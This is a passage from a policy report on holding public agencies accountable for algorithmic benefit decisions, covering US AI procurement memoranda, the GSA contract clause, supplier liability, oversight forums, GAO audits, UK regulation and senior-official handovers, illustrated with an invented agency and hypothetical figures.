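The update that spoiled the invented agency's model came from its supplier, and the agency may not have known about it. A claimant whose payment stopped would still complain to the agency, and rightly, because the law gives the agency the power to pay or withhold the benefit. She has no contract with the supplier and no say in choosing it. An agency can hire a company to build and run a model, and can recover some of the cost of the company's mistakes, but it keeps the duty to explain and correct its own decisions.

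The supplier may have most of what the agency needs for that explanation, including the test results, the logs and the only engineers who know why the scores changed. It has to provide access to them only if the contract or a law requires it. The contract the agency signs therefore helps determine what it can tell a court years later.

### The American purchasing rules

OMB issued M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, on the same day as M-25-21. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

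Contracts must cover privacy, data ownership, the agency's right to keep testing the system, and the safeguards for high-impact uses. They must also protect against lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too expensive, and must bar the supplier from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly consents.

M-25-22 is weaker on updates. Vought only encourages agencies to require that suppliers meet a performance standard before installing a new version, or restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new AI features. A US agency in the invented agency's position could therefore have followed every firm requirement and still had no warning of the update.

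The memorandum also has a drafting flaw. A footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, but M-25-21 uses the phrase "a principal basis". A buyer who relied on the footnote might leave the safeguards out of a contract that needs them.

M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind tools such as Copilot. Agencies may buy an LLM only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral. They must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a "card" that summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores. They can ask for more, such as the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. They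 should also make payment conditional on the relevant requirements, so that they can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach.

Both memoranda appear to still be in force in December 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on M-26-04 in May, and the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the same two principles in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). M-26-04 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

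The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has since written more detailed terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA's clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, although formal rulemaking is still to come. Both the clause and M-26-04 are about LLMs, so neither would automatically cover the invented agency's scoring model. American buyers therefore have firmer terms for a chatbot than for a model that can interrupt a family's income.

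### What the contract has to secure

Without a right to test the model, an agency has only the supplier's figures for how often it is wrong. M-25-22 requires agencies to run their independent tests on data that resembles real cases and that the supplier can't see, and suppliers must allow the access and time. The GSA clause also lets the government test the system as its own staff use it. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a demonstration on a separate copy would not show how the system performs in that use.

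M-25-22 protects an agency's freedom to share test results, but only internally. The contract should also let the agency share them with courts, auditors and claimants' representatives. Otherwise, the agency may know the error rate but be unable to disclose it.

**Logs.** If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the record of what it received and what score it gave may be there too. The agency needs to own those logs and get a copy every day, in a format it can read without the supplier's software. Otherwise it can't tell a claimant why the model flagged her. For AI agents, the GSA clause requires a summary of the steps the system took, but only where the system records them. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

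**Notice of changes.** An agency that isn't told when a supplier changes a model can't know whether the model that flagged a claim was the one it approved. Under the GSA clause, a contractor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. Reviews at the invented agency take three weeks, so 15 days would be too short to learn anything from new claims, and the agency would have to test the new model on old claims with known outcomes.

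The contractor must also report a change that makes the system materially worse, within seven days of identifying it. A contractor that never checks for such changes will have none to report, so the agency should require checks as well.

Sometimes the contractor has little control over when a model is retired either. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November 2026. When another company controls the retirement, a contractor under the GSA clause must pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. An appeal fourteen months after a decision could easily concern a model that nobody can run any more, which is another reason to have the logs.

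**Incidents.** The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the GSA clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. That would cover a leak of government data, but perhaps not a fault that raised thousands of scores without breaking any term. The invented agency's contract should define an incident as anything that may have changed a score wrongly, including a fault the supplier finds at another customer. Without such a term, the agency can't tell when the supplier first knew of a fault or which claimants to contact.

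**Appeals and inquiries.** An agency may be able to tell an appeal panel the score but need the supplier to explain how the model produced it. M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the high-impact safeguards, which include appeals, but does not specify what help the supplier must give. The invented agency could require the supplier to answer in writing within ten working days, and to provide documents and a knowledgeable witness for any court or official inquiry, at a price fixed in advance.

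In most appeals this need not expose trade secrets, although suppliers will object that it does. A claimant is more likely to need the wage figure that went into the model than details of how the model works. An inquiry that does need those details could examine them in private.

**Exit.** Under M-25-22, as soon as an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of its data, any date when access will end and a plan for the transfer. The GSA clause requires the supplier to delete government data at the end of the contract, including backups and any model weights tuned for the government, unless told otherwise in writing. This is good for privacy, but if nobody has copied the logs first, the agency will have ordered its own evidence destroyed and couldn't answer appeals that depend on the old supplier's scores. Before the deletion starts, someone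 should check the exported files by finding a few known claims in them.

### How much a public buyer can demand

The GSA clause shows how hard these terms are to get, even for a buyer of that size. The first version, in March 2026, met substantial resistance from industry. The June version exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped what contractors pay toward decommissioning, and gave them a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

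The cap was kept, so if an agency ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays decommissioning costs only up to 25 percent of the order's value. On a hypothetical order of 400,000 dollars, the agency would bear any decommissioning costs above 100,000 dollars.

But GSA also strengthened the government's power to suspend an LLM. The June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with the LLM's performance problems, and the final clause allows it at any time. The clause also overrides any conflicting "click-wrap" terms, so an employee can't give up the government's negotiated terms by clicking "accept".

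Some concessions improved the clause. GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable that requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries thought the shorter version left officials less room, though still some, to put political pressure on suppliers.

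A small benefits agency has far less power than GSA, and often buys through a reseller that did not build the model. Vought concedes in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Buyers do better when they share information. An OMB memorandum of 31 March 2026 has agencies require technology suppliers to disclose prices and usage, with no limit on sharing the information across government, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*. M-25-22 had already directed GSA to build a shared library of contract language and negotiated costs, though only federal executive agencies can use it. The invented agency could similarly agree on one set of terms with other benefits offices that want the same model.

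Many of these rights would be worthless to a buyer without the skill to use them, though there is less evidence about buyers' skill. M-25-22 calls for a team with expertise in areas such as purchasing, law, privacy and budgeting, and tells officials to prepare for a more active role in monitoring performance. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that digital skills were scarce outside specialist units. Zava, who advises private buyers, says that a period for evaluating a new version is useless to a buyer without its own set of tests. The invented agency needs a few hundred old claims that the supplier has never seen, and somebody who can run them through a new version within a week. If it can't afford both that person and a long contract, it should hire the person.

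### Who should bear the liability

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that powerful technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations often have less power and money, and the committee thought them badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. It had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence.

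The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

The argument for holding the agency responsible instead is that it controls how the system is used. Suppose a supplier sells the same scoring model to two agencies. One uses it to choose files for a desk check, and the other stops payments whenever the model flags someone. Only the second agency's use leaves anyone without rent money, and the supplier may never have seen the manual that requires staff to stop the payments. If the supplier had to pay for that harm, it would probably raise its price for both agencies, and the careless one would have little reason to change its manual.

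Nvidia used similar reasoning when it commented on the GSA clause. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." He was discussing contractors' obligations under that clause, not compensation for people harmed, and Nvidia has an interest in the answer because it develops models. Still, it is sensible to tie a company's duties to what it does.

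The committee's own principle, that whoever can best prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it, supports much of the contrary case. A supplier can best prevent a faulty update, while an agency can best prevent a payment from stopping too early. The committee is most persuasive about contracts in which a weak buyer has to accept risks it can't see. The law could forbid suppliers to disclaim liability for unannounced changes, false test results and faults they knew about, while leaving agencies liable for how they use the output. Whichever of them is liable, the claimant should be able to deal only with the agency.

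### Separating the faults in the invented update

Suppose the supplier installed the update without warning. In the invented figures, the number of people wrongly flagged rose from 8,000 to 13,200 a year, or 100 more each week. The stopping rule took eight weeks to halt the model, because the agency needed a month to collect flags and then three weeks to review them. By then, the updated model had wrongly flagged 800 extra people.

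The supplier was at fault for changing the model unannounced, apparently without checking it on claims like the agency's. That change caused all 800 extra flags. But the number of flags had jumped by half in the first week, and the agency's technical adviser should have investigated then. If nobody did, the agency shares the fault for up to 700 of the 800. The agency alone decided that a flag stops a payment, so it is responsible for the lost income of the whole group. It also can't blame the update for the 1,230 or so people whom the old version would have wrongly flagged in the same eight weeks (again, on the invented figures).

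The agency's and the supplier's shares of responsibility overlap and need not add up to 100 percent. Carelessness by either does not excuse carelessness by the other.

The agency withheld 480,000 dollars from the 800 invented households, at 200 dollars a week each for three weeks. It should repay this at once, and it can't recover the money from the supplier, because it owed it to the households all along. It could claim from the supplier the cost of the extra reviews and any compensation it pays for late rent or overdraft charges. That claim would be reduced by a share for the agency's own delay and limited by any cap it accepted in the contract.

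If the supplier gave 30 days' notice and a working test copy that the agency never opened, most of the blame would fall on the agency, unless the supplier had seen the flags jump in its own tests and left that out of the notice. If the contract did not require notice at all, the supplier may not have breached it, and the chief executive would have to explain to parliament why the agency signed it.

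## Giving outsiders the power to demand an answer

The invented agency's chief executive will explain a bad contract to parliament only if parliament asks, and parliament may not know there is anything to ask about. The agency's internal safeguards are also weak, because the head of monitoring and the stopping rule depend on managers wanting them to work. If managers lose interest, someone outside must be able to get the agency's records and, if necessary, make it change.

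### Rules that the public cannot enforce

M-25-21 contains most of the American safeguards for high-impact AI, but it gives the public no way to enforce them. In a footnote about what should happen if a court blocks part of it, Vought writes that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

Suppose an American counterpart of the invented agency never did its impact assessment. M-25-21 would require it to stop using the model, but a claimant whose payment had stopped could not sue under the memorandum to make the agency comply. She would have to sue under another law, such as the benefits statute or the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and that law might not require anyone to test a model. The agency reports on its safeguards to OMB, which is part of the same executive branch and wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

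One reason to keep such rules internal is that officials would make fewer and vaguer commitments if every missed form could start a lawsuit. Internal rules also produce documents that outsiders can use later, and a missing assessment might help a claimant who sues on other grounds. But a legislature could leave the detailed rules internal and still give everyone an enforceable right to written reasons and to a fresh decision by a person. M-25-21 instead lets the agency judge when an appeal is appropriate.

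### Who can ask, and what they can order

Seven kinds of forum can call a public body to account. Their powers differ between countries, so this table lists the powers each usually has, with a real case to show how slow each can be.

| Forum | Who can start it | What it can compel | What it can order | Time in a real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The affected person | The file on that decision | A new decision in that case | Nine months for Grant Bauserman's protest in Michigan |
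| Court | Someone the decision harmed, sometimes a campaign group | Documents and often testimony | Payment, or an end to an unlawful method | Over eight more years until a court approved the settlement of his lawsuit |
| Auditor | The legislature or the auditor | Agency records | Usually nothing; it recommends | 18 months for an audit of data access at six US agencies |
| Inspector general | The inspector general, often after a tip | Agency records, and outsiders' documents by subpoena | Nothing; it recommends | Still investigating a year after allegations at the US labor relations board |
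| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint, often the ombudsman too | Usually files and explanations | Usually nothing; it recommends | Dutch report in 2017, but most families waited years for compensation |
| Data protection authority | Anyone whose data the agency uses, or the authority | Information about the use of personal data | In Europe, a halt to that use, or a fine | Dutch ruling in 2020 on a model in use since 2013 |
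| Legislature | Its members, usually a majority | Witnesses and documents | New laws or budgets, rarely redress for one person | 14 months for the UK Joint Committee's inquiry into AI |

A claimant can start an appeal in an afternoon, but the panel can change only the decision in her own case. An auditor can examine all 10,000 of the invented agency's flags, but she cannot force an audit, and nobody has to act on the auditor's report. A court can do more than either, but few claimants can afford to go to one. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support.

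Claimants would also win more easily if they did not have to prove how the software went wrong. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. This would suit benefits cases, where the claimant has only her payslips and the agency holds the logs.

Data protection authorities come closest to combining access with the power to give orders. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British authority, told the committee that new powers would let the office compel witnesses and require technical reports from third parties at the provider's expense. An agency could then no longer avoid answering by saying that only its supplier understands the model. But these authorities deal with personal data, and a scheme can handle data properly while misapplying benefits law.

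Legislatures can ask about anything, but ministers can often ignore them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights can require documents and witnesses, yet its terms of reference exclude individual cases. The government's answer to the committee's report on AI was overdue by mid-November, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

The forums would be more useful if they passed cases to each other. For example, an appeal panel that finds the same fault in several of the invented agency's decisions could have a duty to tell the auditor, who would then check whether the fault affects everyone.

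### What 400 appeals can and cannot show

Suppose the invented agency removes its review officers, so that every flag automatically triggers a demand for repayment and the agency learns of a mistake only when someone appeals. The model still wrongly flags 8,000 people. If 5 percent of them appeal and win, the agency sees 400 errors. Out of 10,000 flags, that looks like an error rate of 4 percent, when the true rate is 80 percent. An appeal rate of 5 percent is plausible, since only about 7 percent of Michigan's fraud cases went through appeals.

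The agency cannot calculate the number of wrong flags from the 400 successful appeals, because it does not know what share of wrongly flagged people appeal. There could be 4,000 wrong flags if 10 percent appealed, or 800 if half did. The trend can mislead too. In the invented example, the supplier's update raised the number of wrong flags to 13,200. If the agency also started sending a more confusing letter and only 3 percent of those people appealed, successful appeals would fall to 396, and managers could report a slight improvement.

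The share of appeals that succeed is no more reliable, because it also depends on how many people appeal without good reason. If 5 percent of the 2,000 people who really were overpaid appealed and lost, 400 out of 500 appeals would succeed, or 80 percent, which happens to match the true error rate. With the same model, the success rate would be 50 percent if 20 percent of those people appealed, perhaps to delay repayment, and 95 percent if only 1 percent did.

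The people who appeal may also be unrepresentative of those wronged. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 can get free advice and 14 percent of them appeal, while only 2 percent of the other 6,000 do. The total is again 400, but seven in ten appeals come from a quarter of the people wronged. A fault that mainly affected people without advice would hardly show up in the appeals.

A random sample avoids these problems. If an auditor checked 400 of the 10,000 flags at random, the result would almost certainly be within five points of 80 percent, and the check would take no more work than hearing 400 appeals. The agency should still read its appeals closely, because claimants bring evidence that is not in its files, such as payslips.

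### An auditor without the records

A recent audit by GAO, Congress's auditor, shows how little an auditor can establish when agencies do not cooperate. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told agency heads to give its central office prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. DOGE also had teams inside the agencies. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what data the teams at six agencies could see and whether they followed security rules. The audit concerned people's access to data, not AI, but an auditor examining an AI model would need similar records.

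In GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the Education Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said their teams had access to more than 23 systems between them. The agencies used these systems, which held personal information, to manage contracts, grants, staff and money. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not answer questions about access, and neither they nor NOAA answered questions about security controls.

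GAO could establish only minor facts from what it received. Five of the six team members at Education had signed the rules for using its systems. At the consumer bureau, six had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training. But GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal details or change data, which matters much more. The audit therefore provides no evidence about whether anyone misused the data.

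*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The consumer bureau also complained of "an undue burden on its operations". GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such information, kept it as confidential as the agencies must, and had a legal right to it regardless of their concerns.

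NOAA's general counsel said GAO could not audit the agency at the request of a ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a congressional committee. If that view prevailed, a party that controlled both Congress and the presidency could decide whether GAO audited that party's administration at Congress's request.

GAO had better access at the Treasury, which allowed it to recommend specific fixes. It identified 14 relevant security controls and checked them against the Treasury's documents on DOGE's access to three payment systems. In April 2026, it reported specific weaknesses and one case in which a team member had not properly secured information. It made six recommendations, including setting security tools to block unencrypted payment information. But an auditor cannot order fixes, and the Treasury bureau responsible had carried out none of the recommendations by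 September.

Even a clear finding may not answer the original question. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had accessed the systems it examined between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But according to GAO, the allegations that an IT employee took to Congress concerned unlawful access by DOGE staff who arrived in March, and the alleged access began before the period the audit covered.

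Agencies resisted GAO before DOGE existed. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information. Members of Congress had to intervene, and GAO then exposed errors in the department's work. The intervention worked because people with power over the department wanted the answer. GAO has less support from OMB now. The Daily Herald reported that OMB's director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist.

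GAO can sue for records, but its one well-known attempt failed in 2002, when a judge dismissed its suit over a White House energy task force. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. Other outsiders have found the courts slow. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a watchdog group's lawsuit seeking DOGE's records in October 2026 (Scripps News, *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records*, 2026), three months after DOGE's temporary organisation closed.

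An auditor of the invented agency should therefore be able to see records without asking for each one. The law could give the auditor permanent read-only access to the model's logs and review results, and require a record of what the auditor opens. The agency would have 20 working days to hand over any other document the auditor requested or ask a judge for permission to withhold it. To withhold a document, the agency would have to start the lawsuit itself, and it would no longer benefit from delay. A judge could still protect material that might damage the agency in another case.

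### One AI regulator or many existing ones

In Britain, the dispute is about whether to create a new forum. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent regulator, set up by law. It would be the central contact for anyone worried about a use of AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the regulator could also take systems off the market.

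The committee's summary refers to holding "AI providers" to account. Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, was more explicit about government. In September 2026 it proposed an authority that would answer to parliament, oversee AI across the public sector, require audits and block deployments, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

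Supporters of a new body point out that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI and none works only on AI (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Holmes argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that so many regulators without AI expertise look in practice like "no competent regulator at all". Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. Malcolm and Stephenson confirmed that their bodies could not refuse approval to a new AI product.

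The government prefers to let each regulator handle AI in its own field. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, records evidence given in February 2026 by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. He argued that the same legal duties apply whether an organisation uses AI or a simpler statistical method, and that specific harms are easier to regulate than a general technology. People who suffer harm can already go to court or to the Information Commissioner. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wanted any coordinating body to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to the regulator, which has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

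Narayan's answers also showed gaps in this approach. He had not seen a single analysis of where AI regulation falls short, and he worried that enforcement might not keep up with harm. Each department is responsible for its own ethics, and the Government Digital Service provides common standards. When an MP asked what powers the service had to enforce them, Narayan offered to write to her because the matter was not part of his job.

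Regulators' funding may matter as much as their structure. Stephenson said the government should first fund existing regulators properly. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35 percent cut over ten years. She named social security as one of the less regulated areas. The tax authority had tried to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 percent of cases the claimant had not left permanently. Some had come home by a route the data missed, such as the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland.

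For public services, the government should start by giving one existing regulator responsibility for automated benefit decisions, with money, access to records and the power to suspend a system. This would be quicker than building a new body, and it would also cover systems that don't use machine learning. Robodebt and Michigan's system both applied written rules, so a regulator limited to machine learning might have had to turn their victims away. A new AI regulator would make more sense for general-purpose models, which no single sector covers. In either case, claimants need a single place to send complaints, and the regulators can decide among themselves who replies.

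### Which consequences change an agency's conduct

Requiring an agency to correct every similar case probably does most to change its conduct, because the cost rises with the number of errors. Suppose the invented agency recovers 1,000 dollars from each of the 2,000 people who were overpaid, for a total of 2 million dollars. It owes 300 dollars in compensation to each person it wrongly pursued. If it pays only the 400 who appealed, compensation comes to 120,000 dollars and the agency keeps most of what it recovered. If it has to pay all 8,000 people it wrongly pursued, compensation comes to 2.4 million dollars and the model loses money.

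Without review officers, the agency would have to reopen all 10,000 flags to find the people it had wrongly flagged, because it would not know which 8,000 were wrong. The five officers it cut would have needed a year to do this.

Compensation by itself may only move public money, as the Dutch fine did. It can have more effect if the agency subtracts it from the savings reported for the model, so that anyone deciding whether to keep the model sees its real cost. People should get the money whether or not it deters anyone.

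Suspending the system changes what happens to claimants that day. It also gives managers a reason to fix the fault, because they can't use the tool until they do. In a one-month suspension, the invented agency would miss about 170 overpayments, worth 170,000 dollars. That is a modest loss if the model is sending false demands to hundreds of people a month. But suspending a model that speeds up payments could delay money that people need, so the forum should first require a manual process to be ready.

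Discipline works on individuals, and only while they are still in their posts. It can encourage honesty if it punishes officials who lie, destroy records or ignore a written warning. If it also punishes officials who report their own mistakes, officials will stop reporting them.

Cutting the agency's whole budget is the least promising penalty because, like a fine, it could leave the agency with fewer review officers. A legislature that wants a financial threat could withhold funds for the model and keep funding the reviewers. These arguments rest more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results. But the Treasury's inaction on GAO's recommendations suggests that a report can be easy to ignore when ignoring it has no consequences.

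### Whether more forums make officials defensive

Officials who expect a judge, an auditor and a parliamentary committee to read their notes may write fewer candid ones and avoid sensible risks. Answering requests also takes time. If seven forums each sent the invented agency two requests a year and each took 40 hours to answer, staff would spend 560 hours a year on them, enough time to review 700 flagged claims.

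This is a good argument against duplication, but not against outside scrutiny. GAO cannot punish anyone, and agencies still withheld records from it, so weakening a forum does not make officials open. The SBA did not answer GAO, though it had replied to its own inspector general's questions about AI. The subjects were different, but the contrast suggests that the SBA's silence was not simply due to having too many questions to answer.

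A government can reduce defensiveness by making scrutiny more predictable. It can tell officials in advance which records outsiders will see, and protect those who promptly report an honest mistake. Forums can share evidence where the law allows, so the agency doesn't have to answer the same question seven times. The invented agency could keep one file on the model, with its test results, changes and monthly error rates, and give every forum a copy. Each forum would still have its own questions, but without the file, most of the 560 hours would probably go into finding and checking the same facts.

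## Making responsibility outlast people and governments

A forum may not ask its questions until years after an agency approved a model. By then the officials who signed the approval may have left, a reorganisation may have split up their offices, or a new government may have withdrawn the rules they followed.

### Staff turnover

Suppose the invented agency's chief executive, head of payments and head of digital all signed the original approval, and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year. Each then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of still being there after five years. The chance that all three are still there is 0.33³, or about 3.5 percent, roughly one in 28.

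This assumes that each person leaves independently of the others. On the same assumption, there is a 30 percent chance that none of the three remains. But departures tend to cluster, because a scandal or an election can remove several senior people within a month. If the three always left together, the chance that none remained would be 67 percent.

Departures also leave posts empty. Apart from the minister, the invented agency's table of roles lists five officials who each hold a post alone. At the same rate of turnover, the chance that at least one of them leaves in any year is two in three. If the agency takes three months to fill each post, at least one of the five is empty about a fifth of the time. The stopping rule relies on the head of monitoring, so if that post is empty for three months, three bad months could pass without anyone acting on them.

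The agency should therefore attach every duty to a post, and each letter of appointment should list the use cases that come with the job. M-25-21 requires a signature accepting a system's risk but does not require a new one when the signer leaves, so a system can run for years on the authority of someone who has retired. A new chief executive of the invented agency should have 90 days to sign a new acceptance, change the safeguards or stop the model.

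Each post also needs a named deputy who is already authorized to use its powers. If the head of monitoring falls ill and the deputy has to ask for authority to pause the model, the agency will miss its two-day limit. The deputy should come from outside the payments chain, as the head of monitoring does, and for the same reason.

Agencies should also report vacancies to someone outside. Vought requires American agencies to tell OMB within 30 days when their chief AI officer changes or the post falls vacant. Giving notice does not oblige the agency to appoint anyone by a particular date, and the rule does not cover the officials who accept the risk of individual systems. A temporary appointment may not help much. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, observes that some chief AI officers serve only in an acting role, or combine the job with unrelated work and have little support.

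British financial firms have a stricter deadline. A firm can use temporary cover for 12 weeks when a senior manager's post needs a new holder. A regulator used to have to approve the successor within that time, but since April 2026 the firm has only had to apply for approval by then, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026).

### Handovers in British finance

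That deadline is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the United Kingdom introduced in 2016 after the financial crisis. Senior managers in finance need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. Firms must also certify that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce the regime.

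The FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* (2021) requires firms in its scope to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers, when they start, everything they could reasonably expect to need to do the job well. The new manager's supervisor must get the material too. Firms must also have a handover policy and keep records of what they did.

Under the accompanying guidance, the handover material should cover possible rule breaches and any unresolved concerns raised by a regulator. It should show which problems to deal with first and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The firm should get the departing manager to contribute. A signed handover certificate is one way to do this, but the FCA does not require one and accepts that it will sometimes be impractical.

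People can also leave without warning, through illness or death. TISA, a trade association for investment and savings firms, describes the usual solution in *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)* (2019): a "living will" that each senior manager keeps up to date while still in the job.

At the invented agency, the head of payments might write in such a document that the 15 percent stopping threshold was a compromise, that one employer's payroll software has twice sent the wrong wage figures, and that the supplier has promised a fix but probably won't deliver it by spring. The register would contain none of this. A successor who read the document could check the wage figures for that employer's workers in the first week.

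### How far the regime would work in government

The evidence that the regime works is encouraging but weak. In 2020 the PRA found that senior people took greater responsibility for their actions and were easier to hold to account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered 120 firms, less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so financial institutions. The firms were also reporting on themselves to their own regulator. The 95 percent figure is for the whole regime, so it cannot show whether handovers make a difference.

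DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA also found an unwelcome effect, a lack of diversity in recruitment. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) adds that the PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervising firms and acknowledges that cases against individuals take a long time. Any benefit by 2020 therefore probably came mostly from making people's duties clear, and less from punishing anyone.

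Clear duties are the easiest part for government to copy. A public body could adopt statements of responsibilities and living wills right away, and doing so would take a few days of each senior official's time.

The outside regulator is harder to copy. A bank must satisfy the FCA or PRA about a candidate, but few people would want an unelected regulator to veto a minister. It would be more acceptable for an auditor to check that senior officials had written their handover notes and that their successors had read them.

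Officials also find it harder to be candid. A bank's handover note stays between the bank and its regulators unless a case goes to court, but a journalist may be able to get an official's note under a freedom of information law. Officials who expect that will leave out the judgement and opinion that make a note useful. The law could let the auditor read the notes at once but delay publication of the opinions in them for several years.

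Ten years of experience also shows which paperwork to leave out. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target, shared with the two regulators, of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Several respondents to its consultation said that the annual certificates for less senior staff had become a formality. Respondents also objected to updating statements of responsibilities for small changes, such as interim cover.

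It is risky to stop recording interim cover, because people most easily lose track of who is in charge when a temporary holder steps in. The invented agency could record it with one dated line in the register, without changing the full statement.

### The Pentagon's Responsible AI office

Even a good handover depends on the post still existing, and a reorganisation can abolish the post, move it or leave it empty. The best recent evidence of this comes from the US Department of Defense. On 14 October 2026, GAO reported on the department's approach to "Responsible AI", its name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. The department also expects these efforts to speed up adoption.

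The Pentagon has reorganised its AI leadership repeatedly since 2018. It closed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and gave the work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. The arrangement was meant to create an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

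The department's main forum for Responsible AI was a working council dating from May 2021. Officials told GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department thought collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI. The Air Force was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what others had done.

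The council has met again since then, but it still has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

The office was also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

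GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, among them the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI use case. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject | Answers about the ten use cases |
|---|---|
| Oversight body | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |
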